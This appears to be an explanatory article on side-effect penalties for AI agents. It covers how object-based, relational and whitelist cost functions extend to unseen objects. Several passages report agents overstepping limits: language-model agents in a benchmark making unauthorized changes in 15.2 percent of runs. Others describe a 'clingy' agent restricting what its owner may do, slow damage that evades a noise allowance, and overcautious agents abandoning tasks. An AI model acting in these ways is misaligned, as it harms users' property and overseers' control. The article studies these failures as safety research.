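# Object-Based and Relational Cost Functions for Side Effects: How a Learned Penalty Reaches Objects Never Seen in Training

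## Side effects, penalties and describing a scene as objects

In AI research, a side effect is a change that an agent (a robot or program that chooses its own actions) makes to the world and that its task did not call for. Designers tend to reward an agent only for finishing its task, which gives it no reason to avoid damaging whatever is in its way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that later papers often reuse, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. Commercial products have also had side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

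An owner who worries that an agent will break a vase can add a penalty for breaking it. A penalty, or cost, is a number subtracted from the agent's reward when it causes an unwanted change. But nobody can list every possible disruption in advance, so Amodei and colleagues asked what to do about "many different kinds of 'vase'", such as electrical sockets and the walls of the room.

Suppose a household robot has broken three vases and its owner penalized it each time. The robot now encounters a fourth. This vase is an unseen object, meaning that it was not in the data from which the robot learned the penalty, but it belongs to a kind (a category of objects) that the robot has encountered before. Object-based cost functions attach the penalty to kinds of objects, their properties and the relations between them, with the aim of applying it to the fourth vase too.

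### Rewards, penalties and learning them from people

Researchers usually model the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a description of the world at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The robot looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total discounted reward.

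A side-effect penalty enters as a second term. In the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use, the agent receives at each step

r(s, a) − β × d(s′, b)

where s′ is the state that follows the action, b is a baseline state for comparison (for instance, the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing), d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how much the difference matters. They illustrate the balance with a vase and an omelette. Walking around a vase costs a few extra steps, so a moderate penalty is enough to make the detour worthwhile. An omelette requires broken eggs, and there the task reward should outweigh the penalty.

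Their own choice of d averages, over all states, how much harder each state has become to reach, and it needs no list of precious objects. Breaking a fourth vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, so the penalty covers an unseen object without any learning, provided that the state description includes the vase. However, it also counts changes nobody minds. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that such a measure ignores human preferences and may penalize welcome side effects. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the state. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can be described as a constant environment or as a constantly changing one.

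The alternative is to learn from people which changes matter. Amodei and colleagues proposed learning the side-effect part of the objective separately from the task part, because side effects may be more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, and a factory robot will probably need to avoid very similar objects.

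Such learning can use explicit feedback, as when the owner penalizes each broken vase. It can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward or cost function from demonstrated behavior. For example, a person who keeps walking around vases gives evidence about what they would mind. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a common form of the method. The learner assumes that people produce a trajectory ξ (a sequence of states and actions) with probability proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R is the unknown reward, and searches for the R that makes the demonstrations most likely. In the paper's experiments, R is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the robot's gripper and each object.

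Amin and colleagues distinguish two ways a reward learned like this can fail on new objects. First, it may have captured the wrong thing from the start. Someone who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop may teach the robot to avoid laptops, when they meant to teach it to keep liquids away from electronics. Second, the reward may be right about the training objects but still return arbitrary values for an object it has no data on.

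Both can happen with the vases. Suppose all three were blue, made of glass and standing on the hall table. A penalty on breaking vases then fits the data no better than a penalty on breaking blue things, glass things or anything on that table. If people object to losing a vase, color is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the penalty in the training data but is not what they object to. Which of these penalties the robot can represent depends on how its designers describe the scene to it.

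### One scene, four descriptions

Here is the hall table, with the fourth vase on it, in four formats.

| Format | What the robot receives |
|---|---|
| Pixels | A grid of color values |
| Fixed list of features | vase1_intact = no; vase2_intact = no; vase3_intact = no; door1_open = yes |
| Set of objects with attributes | {type: vase, color: blue, size: 30 cm, position: (2, 5)}; {type: mug, color: white, size: 9 cm, position: (2, 6)} |
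| Objects plus relations | The same objects, with on(vase4, table1), beside(mug1, vase4), fragile(vase4) |

The pixel format doesn't mark where the vase ends and the table begins, so the penalty function must learn to identify the vase as well as to penalize damage to it.

The feature list has no entry for the fourth vase. Adding one would not help much, because nothing in the list connects vase4_intact to the three entries the robot has learned about. Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, criticized lists with one yes-or-no entry for every property of every named object for this reason. They also showed that naming objects multiplies the number of states. A small world of stacked blocks had 12 distinct arrangements, but 5,760 states once every block had a name, and 172,800 with one more block. They tried describing objects by their role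 instead, as in "the cup that I am holding", so that it would not matter whether the cup was cup3 or cup7. In the main experiments, the agents with role-based descriptions never learned the task as well as the best agent with named blocks, partly because they could not see whatever they were not attending to. The agents were rewarded for picking up a green block, and there was no side-effect penalty.

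When a scene is described as a set of objects, every object has the same format, so a fourth vase is one more item of a kind the cost function already handles. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, divide an object's attributes into intrinsic ones (type, color, size) and extrinsic ones (position, velocity and so on). A separate detector usually supplies the objects, but some neural networks learn to find them unaided and store each in a slot, a vector for what the network has grouped as one object. However, the list of types in Derstroff and colleagues' system is fixed before training, so an unseen object of an unlisted type has no code of its own.

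A list of objects does not guarantee better learning. Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games and scored them on a scale where 1 is roughly human level. An agent that received clean object data with absolute screen positions scored 0.54, below the 0.69 of an agent that saw only pixels. Giving the positions relative to the player's own character raised the score to 1.10. When the experimenters altered the games after training, the score fell by 4 percent with relative positions and by 30 percent with absolute positions. These scores measure task reward, so they are not direct evidence about penalties. They do suggest that much of the benefit comes from leaving out irrelevant information, such as an object's absolute position on the screen.

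The last format adds predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of given objects, such as fragile(X) or on(X, Y). A scene graph stores the same information as a network, with objects as nodes and relations as edges. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim of relational reinforcement learning, the older research tradition behind this format, as learning policies that generalize because they rest on objects and relations. *Relational Abstractions for Generalized Reinforcement Learning on Symbolic Problems* (2022) gives the example of a feature, "running", that is applied to a network of computers and returns the set of computers that are currently up. The feature is not tied to particular computers, so it works unchanged on a network with different machines or more of them. In the same way, a penalty on breaking any X for which fragile(X)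 is true applies to a new vase. Relations can also express the point of the coffee-and-laptop demonstration, since "a liquid near electronics" is a fact about a pair of objects. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects, and twenty objects already make 190 pairs.

### Free, locked and unknown features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) is a good starting point for object-based costs because its agent handles side effects carefully but still treats every object separately. The paper describes a state as a list of feature values, such as the agent's location, the position of each box, whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The agent sorts these features into free features, which it may change, locked features, which it must never change, and unknown features, which the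 user has not told it about. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

In the paper's example, the agent has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Two other routes require pushing aside box b1 or box b2, either of which may hold something fragile, and then opening door d2. A longer route goes around all the boxes but still requires opening d2. The agent plans under a hard constraint that it never enter a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. This constraint leaves the reward unchanged, though the paper mentions a heavy penalty as another way to encode the same rule.

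Since the constraint can rule out every good route, the agent may ask the user one question about at most k features. It first discards features that no optimal plan would change, such as a third box that is out of the way. Among questions about the remaining features, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the value it could lose by not asking a better question.

The main analysis assumes that the agent can infer nothing about one feature from the user's answer about another, so it can't conclude from permission to move b1 that it may move b2. In the experiments each carpet is a separate unknown feature, and an agent told that nine carpets may get dirty still treats the tenth as forbidden. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, kept the assumption in grids with up to 40 carpets and left relaxing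 it to future work. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues remark that if all boxes are known to share the same status, the agent needs to ask about only one. This in effect attaches the penalty to a kind of object, although someone has to tell the agent that the boxes belong together. Boxes could easily differ in status, since one may hold towels and the next wine glasses.

If the fourth vase is on this agent's list of features, the vase is safe, because the agent treats every listed feature as locked until told otherwise. But the agent also treats each new footstool and cardboard box as locked, so it must ask about each one or leave it alone. If the vase is missing from the list, no constraint protects it. Object-based costs are meant to remove this limit by letting an answer about one object change what the agent expects of similar objects. They should generalize permissions as well as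 prohibitions, and whitelists (lists of permitted changes, where every change not listed is penalized) are one way to generalize permissions.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a learned side-effect penalty in their 2022 paper. Their agent pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid. Pushing it over one type of surface incurs a penalty of 10, over another 5, and elsewhere nothing. The agent has to learn these penalties from feedback. The learner (a random forest, which averages many decision trees) uses only two features: whether the agent is pushing the box, and the surface type of the current cell. Because it doesn't use the cell's coordinates, what it learns on one patch of rug applies to every patch. With 500 randomly chosen queries, the average penalty fell substantially. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the designers chose the two features that mattered and the agent never encountered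 a new type of surface.

### Three degrees of novelty

"Unseen" covers several cases, some much harder than others. The next sections discuss three of them in order: a new instance that looks familiar, a new instance that looks different, and a new kind of object that shares the relevant property.

A fourth blue glass vase from the same shop is an example of a familiar-looking instance. Almost any method that ignores an object's name and position should protect it, and even a penalty learned from pixels has a fair chance of doing so. The rug experiment also falls in this category because it used known surface types in places where the agent had received no feedback.

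A squat vase of unglazed clay looks little like the three vases the robot broke. A penalty attached to the class "vase" covers it only if the robot recognizes it as a vase. If the detector labels it a flowerpot, the robot may break it even though the cost function is correct. An experimenter who counts only broken vases can't tell whether the detector mislabeled the object or the penalty failed to generalize.

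Recognizing a porcelain teapot as a teapot does not help, because the owner never penalized anything involving teapots. The penalty can apply to the teapot only through a property it shares with the vases, such as fragility. The description has to include that property, and the learner has to have attached the penalty to it instead of to "vase". A penalty this broad will also cover cases it should not. For example, it would penalize the robot for breaking eggs, which are also fragile, even when the robot has been told to make an omelette.

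## How one cost function shared by all objects reaches new ones

One way to make a penalty cover a fourth vase is to write a cost function for a single object and apply it to every object in the scene. Let o_i be the description of object i before the robot acts, and o_i′ its description afterwards. The cost of the whole transition is then

C(s, s′) = Σ_i c(o_i, o_i′)

where the sum runs over all objects in the scene. The function c might return 10 when a vase goes from intact to broken, 2 when a bowl does, and 0 when an object stays as it was. Every object goes through the same c, and only the descriptions differ.

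The total cost is a sum, so the order of the vases in the list doesn't affect it. Because c takes one object at a time, a fourth vase adds a term to the sum but no new parameters to learn.

A cost function over a flat list of features has neither property. Suppose the learner fits w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3, where x1 is 1 if the robot broke vase 1, and so on. One penalized breakage per vase brings each weight to 10, but a weight w4 for a fourth vase would keep its initial value. Using one function c for every vase is the same as requiring all the weights to be equal. It also makes better use of the data, because the three breakages become three examples of one function instead of one example each of three functions.

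A network that maps pixels to a penalty can fit the same three breakages in many ways, and some of those ways depend on where the vase stood in the image. With varied training data, the network may well generalize to the fourth vase, but its form doesn't guarantee this.

The shared function always gives two objects with the same description the same penalty, but that penalty may not be sensible if the description is unlike any in the training data. If the description includes position, c can still learn that breakages matter only on the hall table. Since each term involves a single object, the formula cannot express a penalty that depends on a pair of objects, such as coffee near a laptop.

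### Classes of objects in Markov decision processes

*Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) defines one reward function for each class of objects and sums the rewards over all objects. In its running example, a war game, each dead enemy is worth 10, so the total reward is ten times the number of dead enemies, however many enemies the map contains.

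*An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) adapted the earlier framework and introduced the name "object-oriented Markov decision process". A designer specifies classes of objects and their attributes, and a state consists of the attribute values of all the objects present. The effects of actions are also described by class. In the paper's taxi game, a learner that finds it cannot drive north when a wall touches the taxi's north side applies this to every wall on the map. A learner with a conventional feature list has to discover the blocked moves separately at each location.

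Diuk and colleagues compared an object-oriented learner with another learner as they enlarged the map from 5×5 to 10×10 cells, which raised the number of states from 500 to 7,200. The object-oriented learner needed 529 steps of experience on the small map and 821 on the large one, or 1.55 times as many. The comparison learner went from 1,676 steps to 19,866, or 11.85 times as many. The object-oriented learner also needed less computing time per step on both maps, though only slightly less on the large one (294 milliseconds against 307). The experiment tested how well a model of the world's dynamics transfers. The reward was still an ordinary function of the whole state and action, and there was no side-effect penalty.

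Guestrin and colleagues tested transfer to larger groups of objects, using task reward. They computed a value function (an estimate of long-term reward) for battles of three soldiers against three enemies, with one component shared by all members of a class. Without replanning, soldiers using this value function also won four against four but narrowly lost five against five. The researchers attribute the loss to enemy positions, which their class descriptions left out and which matter more in a larger battle. A shared cost function could fail in a similar way, because a description that is adequate for a room with three vases may omit something that matters in a room with thirty.

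Guestrin and colleagues say their key assumption is that objects in the same class are interchangeable. Vases satisfy this only roughly, since some are heirlooms and others are worth little.

### A vase that the detector may miss

Something has to produce the list of labeled objects that the formula takes as input. Suppose a detector notices a new vase with probability 0.9 and, when it does, labels it a vase with probability 0.8 and a bowl with probability 0.2. The cost function itself correctly assigns 10 to a broken vase and 2 to a broken bowl.

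| Detector output | Probability | Penalty if the robot breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 10 |
| Bowl | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 2 |
| No object | 0.10 | 0 |

The average penalty is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.9 × (8 + 0.4) = 7.56. If a shortcut through the vase saves 8 units of reward, a robot that plans with this average takes the shortcut, although the true cost of 10 should have ruled it out.

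The average also doesn't show what happens to individual vases. A robot that acts on whichever label the detector gives will avoid 72 percent of new vases and break the other 28 percent. A robot that instead weighs both labels by their probabilities computes a penalty of 8.4 once it has noticed an object, which is just enough to protect every vase it notices. It still breaks the 10 percent that the detector misses.

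Raising the penalty helps with only part of this problem. If the penalty for breaking a vase is 11 instead of 10, the average rises to 8.28 and the shortcut is no longer worthwhile. But an undetected vase has no term in the sum, so its penalty is zero whatever number the owner chooses. Misses also aren't necessarily random. A detector that overlooks clear glass against a window may overlook the same vase every day.

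### Sum, mean or maximum

A designer could take the mean or maximum of the costs instead of their sum. Like the sum, both work for any number of objects and don't depend on their order, but the three give very different penalties. The table shows what each returns for a single transition when a broken vase costs 10. In the last row nothing is damaged, but c wrongly returns 0.5 for every object.

| Scene | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
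|---|---|---|---|
| One broken vase among 5 objects | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| One broken vase among 20 objects | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Three broken vases among 20 objects | 30 | 1.5 | 10 |
| No damage, 20 objects, error of 0.5 on each | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging costs over all objects works poorly for side effects. In a room with 20 objects, it shrinks the penalty for breaking the vase from 10 to 0.5, so a shortcut worth 1 outweighs it. The robot could also lower the penalty by having more objects around. Averaging over only the objects that changed doesn't solve this, because the robot could then lower the penalty by harmlessly nudging a few other objects at the same moment.

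The maximum does not depend on how cluttered the scene is, but it adds no penalty for additional damage. Sweeping three vases off the table in one movement is penalized no more than knocking over one.

The sum gets both of these cases right, but small errors add up. With 20 objects, an error of 0.5 on each produces the same penalty as a broken vase, and with 100 objects it produces five times as much. A robot with such a penalty might do nothing in a crowded room. Forcing c to return exactly 0 when a description has not changed removes some of the problem, but a noisy detector will report slight changes in objects nobody touched.

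Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, treat this choice more generally by studying when a model trained on small inputs also works on larger ones. They distinguish two ways an input can grow. It can gain empty elements, such as zeros at the end of a list of numbers, which leave the sum unchanged, or every element can be duplicated the same number of times, which leaves the mean unchanged. They prove that a model transfers across sizes if its output stays the same when the input grows in the chosen way and varies continuously with the input. They argue that the choice has to suit the data and the task.

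A sum of the objects' costs suits side effects better than a mean. An extra mug that nobody touches should add nothing to the penalty, and two identical rooms with one broken vase each contain twice as much damage as one such room. A mean would suit an owner who cares about a rate, such as the share of a warehouse's stock that gets damaged.

### Side-effect penalties learned from feedback

Direct tests of learned side-effect penalties mostly show the penalty carrying over to new places, not to different-looking objects. Besides the rug experiment, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a simulated car that splashes water when it drives through a puddle at high speed. The penalty is 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise, and the learner receives only the car's speed and whether a puddle and a pedestrian are present. Here too, the penalty carries over to a puddle in a new place.

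The researchers then removed the relevant features, so the box-pushing agent no longer received the surface type and the car received only its own speed. The learner could no longer distinguish pushing a box over a rug from pushing it over bare floor, although the feedback on them differed, and both agents became worse at avoiding side effects. A shared cost function has the same limit, since c can only penalize differences that the object descriptions record.

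Subtracting a learned penalty from the task reward seems to be sensitive to errors in what the agent has learned. The main agent in Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments first works out how well it can do its task, then looks for the plan with the fewest side effects among those that give up no more than a set amount of task reward. They also tested an agent that uses subtraction, with a measure of deviation based on a model learned from feedback. That agent did poorly however much feedback it received. Given a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better, and sometimes came close to an agent with full knowledge.

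Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the method with a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a goal. Some cells contain vases, and breaking one carries a penalty of 5 on carpet and 10 on a hard floor. The robot can ask for several kinds of feedback, such as approval of an action, a correction or a demonstration. It picks the kind expected to give the most information for the effort, and concentrates its questions on groups of states where its predictions have been wrong. Across four simulated domains, the resulting penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives the researchers tried.

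Every route in the vase test had side effects. The robot with the learned penalty reached the goal at an average cost of 63.0, compared with 36.0 for a robot that ignored vases and 54.5 for one that knew the true penalties. So avoiding damage required a long detour, which was somewhat longer with the learned penalty than with the true ones.

For each cell, the learner receives only whether it contains a vase and whether it has a carpet. Three combinations occur, so the learned penalty is in effect a table with three rows. A new vase, such as the fourth one, gets the right penalty as soon as the state description marks its cell as containing a vase. The experiment therefore does not test whether the learner can recognize a new vase. Its feedback also came from a simulation instead of from people.

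### Task rewards that transfer to new scenes and objects

Research on task rewards comes closer to testing unfamiliar objects from camera images. Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, in *Graph-Based Reward Learning and Automatic Subtask Discovery for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, compared an object-based reward with one learned from pixels. Their system detects the objects in each video frame and builds a graph in which each node holds an object's class and bounding box, and each edge holds the distance between two objects. A neural network turns each node into a vector and averages the vectors, giving extra weight to objects that have moved and none to the robot. The reward at each moment is the negative distance between the vector for the current scene and the vector for the finished task.

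In a simulated task where a robot has to put objects into target regions, agents trained with this reward succeeded 94.6 percent of the time, averaged over five training runs. The success rate was 0 percent with XIRL, the pixel-based method, and 85 percent with a reward that the simulator's designers wrote by hand.

Much of the gain came from choosing which objects enter the average, rather than from the graph. When Protopapa and colleagues left the robot's nodes in the mean, success fell to 33.3 percent. An earlier graph-based method scored 33.7 percent without the robot's nodes and 0 percent with them. The robot moves more than anything else in the scene, so including it can mask the changes that matter. A vase breaking in the background could be masked in the same way. The paper reports no tests on unseen objects or of a side-effect penalty.

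*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did test new objects, again with a task reward. Its system, FLORA, learns a reward from five demonstrations of a task such as opening a box. A person or a detection model first marks the relevant objects, such as the gripper and the box, in one reference image. In each new scene, a vision model finds the matching regions and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. A language model then writes a short program that converts the motion of those points into a progress score, and an optimizer tunes the numbers in the program. The program never receives colors or textures, so it can't depend on them.

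The researchers used the reward they had learned with one box, unchanged, on two others that differed in color, texture and size but had the same kind of hinge. After practicing on each new box for 30 minutes, a robot arm opened the first in 18 of 20 attempts and the second in 17 of 20. With either a competing reward model trained on images or only a success signal, it opened each box in 0 of 20 attempts. The learned reward thus carried over to what the previous section described as new instances that look different.

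Results in simulation were less clear-cut. Xu and colleagues measured how closely FLORA's ranking of good and bad attempts matched the simulator's. The rank correlation was 0.80 on the original tasks and 0.53 when they changed the objects' color and size, compared with 0.45 for the best competitor.

They credit much of the robustness to the program's symbolic form. To test this, they replaced the program with a neural network that received the same motion data. On the original tasks, the correlation dropped from 0.80 to 0.60, which supports their claim. But with the objects in unfamiliar positions, the program scored only slightly higher than the network, 0.57 compared with 0.52. The variety of the demonstrations had a much larger effect. In a lever-pulling task, the score for unfamiliar positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when the five demonstrations covered only an eighth of the usual range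 of positions. Similarly, an owner whose three broken vases all stood on the hall table should expect the learned penalty to work less well for vases elsewhere.

FLORA also tracks only the objects marked as relevant to the task, so a vase standing next to the box would not be part of the reward.

### Why FLORA's reward shaping would cancel a penalty

It might seem that one could keep FLORA's machinery and have it learn a cost for damage instead of a score for progress. Part of the machinery would defeat the purpose. FLORA uses potential-based reward shaping, in which a function φ, the potential, gives every state a number. In FLORA the number measures progress. At each step the agent receives

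r(s, a) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over two steps, the added terms come to

γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀) + γ × (γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) = γ²φ(s₂) − φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels, and over N steps so does every other intermediate potential, leaving γ^N φ(s_N) − φ(s₀). When γ is below 1 and the process continues indefinitely, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent's actions can't change. Shaping therefore changes how quickly the agent learns but not which policy is best.

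FLORA adds a second potential that records the highest milestone reached so far. Without it, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same total as one that never picked it up. Xu and colleagues prove that this addition also leaves the best policy unchanged.

This is a useful safeguard for a task reward. If the learned score is slightly wrong and rates hovering near the target too highly, the robot may learn more slowly, but hovering does not become the best policy.

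The same property defeats the purpose of a side-effect penalty, which is to change which policy is best. Let φ be −10 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is intact, with γ = 0.9. In the step where the robot breaks the vase, the added term is 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. In every later step it is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1. Discounted back to the moment of the breakage, the later terms add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. They cancel the entire penalty, so the shortcut worth 8 remains attractive. If the run ends after 20 steps, a penalty of about 1.2 is left, which is still far too small to offset the 8.

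To protect the vase with the shared cost, a designer has to subtract that cost directly from the reward, outside any such wrapper, so the safeguard no longer applies. If c gives a clay vase the same penalty as a bowl, the best policy is to break the vase for a shortcut worth 8, and more training will only make the robot better at finding that shortcut.

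## Penalizing changes in what an object is

A shared cost function protects a new vase only if someone has trained it to treat breaking vases as bad. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed whitelisting, which penalizes every change by default, except those on a list of permitted changes. The owner demonstrates what the robot may do to objects, so the method can penalize breaking a vase without any example of a vase breaking.

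### From class probabilities to a penalty

The agent first divides the scene into objects. It gives each object a probability distribution over classes, so the thing on the hall table might be a vase with probability 0.90, a bowl with probability 0.07 and a heap of shards with probability 0.03. After each action the agent updates these probabilities. Turner treats any shift of probability between classes as an effect.

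The agent learns the whitelist from examples, such as videos of people making acceptable changes. If a cook in a video turns an egg into an omelette, the pair egg → omelette goes on the list. The pairs have a direction, so allowing the agent to glue shards back into a vase (shards → vase) does not allow it to break the vase (vase → shards). Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the reachability paper discussed in the first section, commented on the post that this property is very important. Direction lets the penalty distinguish causing irreversible damage from preventing it.

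The agent subtracts Penalty_W(s, s′) from its task reward, where W is the whitelist. Turner makes the penalty proportional to the amount of probability that moves between classes in unlisted ways. A simple way to write this is

Penalty_W(s, s′) = λ × Σ_i Σ_(a→b not in W) m_i(a→b)

where m_i(a→b) is the probability that moves from class a to class b for object i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the robot knocks over the vase and the whitelist does not contain vase → shards.

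| Class | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.90 | 0.03 | −0.87 |
| Shards | 0.03 | 0.90 | +0.87 |
| Bowl | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |

With λ = 10, the penalty is 10 × 0.87 = 8.7, more than the 8 the agent would gain from the shortcut, so the agent avoids it. If vase → shards were on the list, the penalty would be zero. The calculation assumes that the agent still treats the pieces as the object that used to be a vase. The difficulty with this assumption is discussed in a later section.

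A less confident classifier gives less protection. If the probability of "vase" drops from 0.8 to 0.1 while that of "shards" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.7 of the probability shifts. The penalty is then 7, and the shortcut becomes worthwhile.

Class probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has happened. Turner's agent therefore penalizes a shift less the more likely it is to be sensor noise. He points out that an agent could exploit this by causing damage so slowly that each small shift passes for noise.

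### Why the default covers new kinds of objects

A learned list of harms that contains only vase → shards doesn't protect the porcelain teapot from the first section. A whitelist would also lack teapot → shards, but it penalizes any change it doesn't list. The agent therefore doesn't need to know that teapots are fragile, or that anyone ever objected to breaking one.

The default also makes some classification errors harmless. If the classifier mistakes the squat clay vase for a flowerpot, the whitelist still protects it, because flowerpot → shards is not permitted either. In the previous section, a detector that sometimes labeled a vase as a bowl lowered the average penalty to 7.56. A whitelist with a penalty of 10 for either label would raise the average to 9, and the remaining shortfall comes entirely from vases the detector misses. The protection fails if the classifier confuses the vase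 with something the robot may break. For example, a smooth white vase that looks like an egg would be at risk in a kitchen where the robot is allowed to crack eggs.

Turner argues that gaps in the list lead to "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". Wrong entries are more dangerous than missing ones. If the cook in the video drops a glass and nobody edits out the accident, the robot may learn that it is allowed to turn any glass into shards.

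The agent can miss many opportunities, because 50 classes allow 50 × 49 = 2,450 directed changes and the demonstrations will show only some of the acceptable ones. A commenter on Turner's post gave the example of a robot that may paint floor tiles. Its whitelist needs red tile → blue tile, blue tile → red tile, red tile → yellow tile and so on, and no set of videos is likely to include every combination. An agent could generalize to the missing pairs, but one that controls traffic lights might then infer from red light → green light that it may also switch from green to red at any time. Turner agreed that he did not see how to get reasonable generalization here, and said it was unclear how serious the problem was.

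Turner suggests that when a single unlisted change blocks many otherwise good plans, the agent could ask a person for permission to make it. One answer would cover every object of that class, whereas the agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had to ask about each carpet separately. He adds that the agent should be indifferent to whether the person approves, so that it has no reason to manipulate the answer.

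Permission for a whole class can also be too broad. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the idea of a whitelist to software agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. Each of its 201 tasks comes with a list of permitted changes, and the benchmark counts any other change as collateral damage, except for a few routine bookkeeping changes that are always allowed. In one task the agent should cancel a single meeting in a recurring series, and canceling the whole series counts as damage. In another it should answer the later of two similar emails. Replying to the older one is the same type of change made to the wrong object. A rule such as "the agent may reply to emails" would miss this error, so the list has to name the particular message.

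Eleven language models, since superseded by newer versions, made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. These results show that leading models still made changes nobody had asked for, and that a whitelist may need to specify instances as well as kinds. The benchmark uses its lists only to grade the agents, so it doesn't test how an agent with a whitelist penalty would behave.

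### Distance to the nearest permitted change

Turner calls class labels a rough approximation of what he wants and sketches a version without them. A neural network represents each object as a point z in a latent space, a space of numerical vectors in which similar objects should lie close together. The whitelist stores the start and end points of each permitted change. When an object moves from z₁ to z₂, its dissimilarity from the list is

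D(z₁, z₂) = min over (z_start, z_end) in W of [d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end)]

where d is ordinary straight-line distance. The formula finds the permitted change whose start and end points best match what happened, and adds up the two mismatches.

For example, suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the only permitted change is cracking a hen's egg, which moves it from (1, 0) to (1, 3). The robot cracks a slightly larger duck egg, which moves from (1.2, 0) to (1.2, 3). The dissimilarity is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so permission to crack a hen's egg nearly covers cracking a duck egg. A vase that shatters moves from (6, 0) to (6, 4), and its dissimilarity is about 5 + 5.1 = 10.1.

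Taken literally, the formula can penalize a vase more for gathering dust than for shattering. If some dust moves the vase from (6, 0) to (6, 0.1), it scores about 5 + 5.8 = 10.8. A simple fix is to put "no change" on the whitelist for every point, so the penalty can never exceed the distance the object moved. The scores are then 0.1 for the dusty vase, 4 for the shattered one and still 0.4 for the duck egg.

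A harder problem is whether distances in a learned space match how much people mind the changes. Turner thought it reasonable to expect similar objects to lie close together, but wrote that this needed further investigation. Two traffic lights that differ only in color might lie very close together, in which case permitting a switch from red to green would leave almost no penalty on the reverse. A hairline crack might likewise move an antique only a very short distance in the space.

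### The gridworld experiment

Turner tested the version with class labels in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of up to 5×5 cells. He rewarded two agents for reaching a goal square as quickly as possible, and the task reward contained no penalty for breaking objects. One agent was an ordinary Q-learner, which estimates the long-term reward of each action by trial and error. The other was the same kind of learner with a whitelist penalty.

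Simulated sensors supplied each object's class with some uncertainty. Turner drew the probability of the true class from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and repeated the test with eight different standard deviations, from 0 to 0.175. With what he calls reasonable noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level without a side effect, while the Q-learner broke over 80 vases. With more noise, the whitelisting agent still broke almost nothing but failed to complete up to 10 of the 100 levels.

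This experiment directly tests a side-effect penalty, and it shows that noise made the agent overcautious before it made the agent destructive. However, the simulation gave the agent the objects and their possible classes, so the agent never had to find a vase in an image or decide what an unfamiliar object was. The Q-learner was also a weak baseline because it had no reason to avoid vases.

### Changes that other people make

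The whitelist penalty applies no matter who causes the change. If a child is about to knock over the vase, or the owner wants to chop up an old chair, which the whitelist doesn't cover, the robot can avoid a penalty by stopping them. Turner calls such an agent clingy. If the penalty is large compared with the task reward, the agent's easiest plan may be to lock every valuable object away in "protected stasis" before starting work.

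Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, considered this the most damning of the problems Turner listed. He argued that adding a safeguard to an AI that already behaves well should not make it behave badly, and that whitelisting fails this test. Applying the penalty only to the immediate effects of each action would not help much, because the agent would then face no penalty if every vase fell over just after it finished.

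Krakovna suggested adding an inaction baseline, like the one in the first section, so that the agent receives a penalty only for unlisted changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. If the child would have broken the vase anyway, the robot receives no penalty for letting it happen. The agent needs a simulator or a causal model of its surroundings to apply the baseline.

Turner replied that this leaves a problem when people react to the agent. Suppose the robot moves a vase to the left, and the vase's owner, who could not reach it before, decides to smash it. In the predicted world without the robot's action, the vase survives, so the robot receives the penalty for the owner's decision. The robot therefore still has a reason to restrict what the owner can do.

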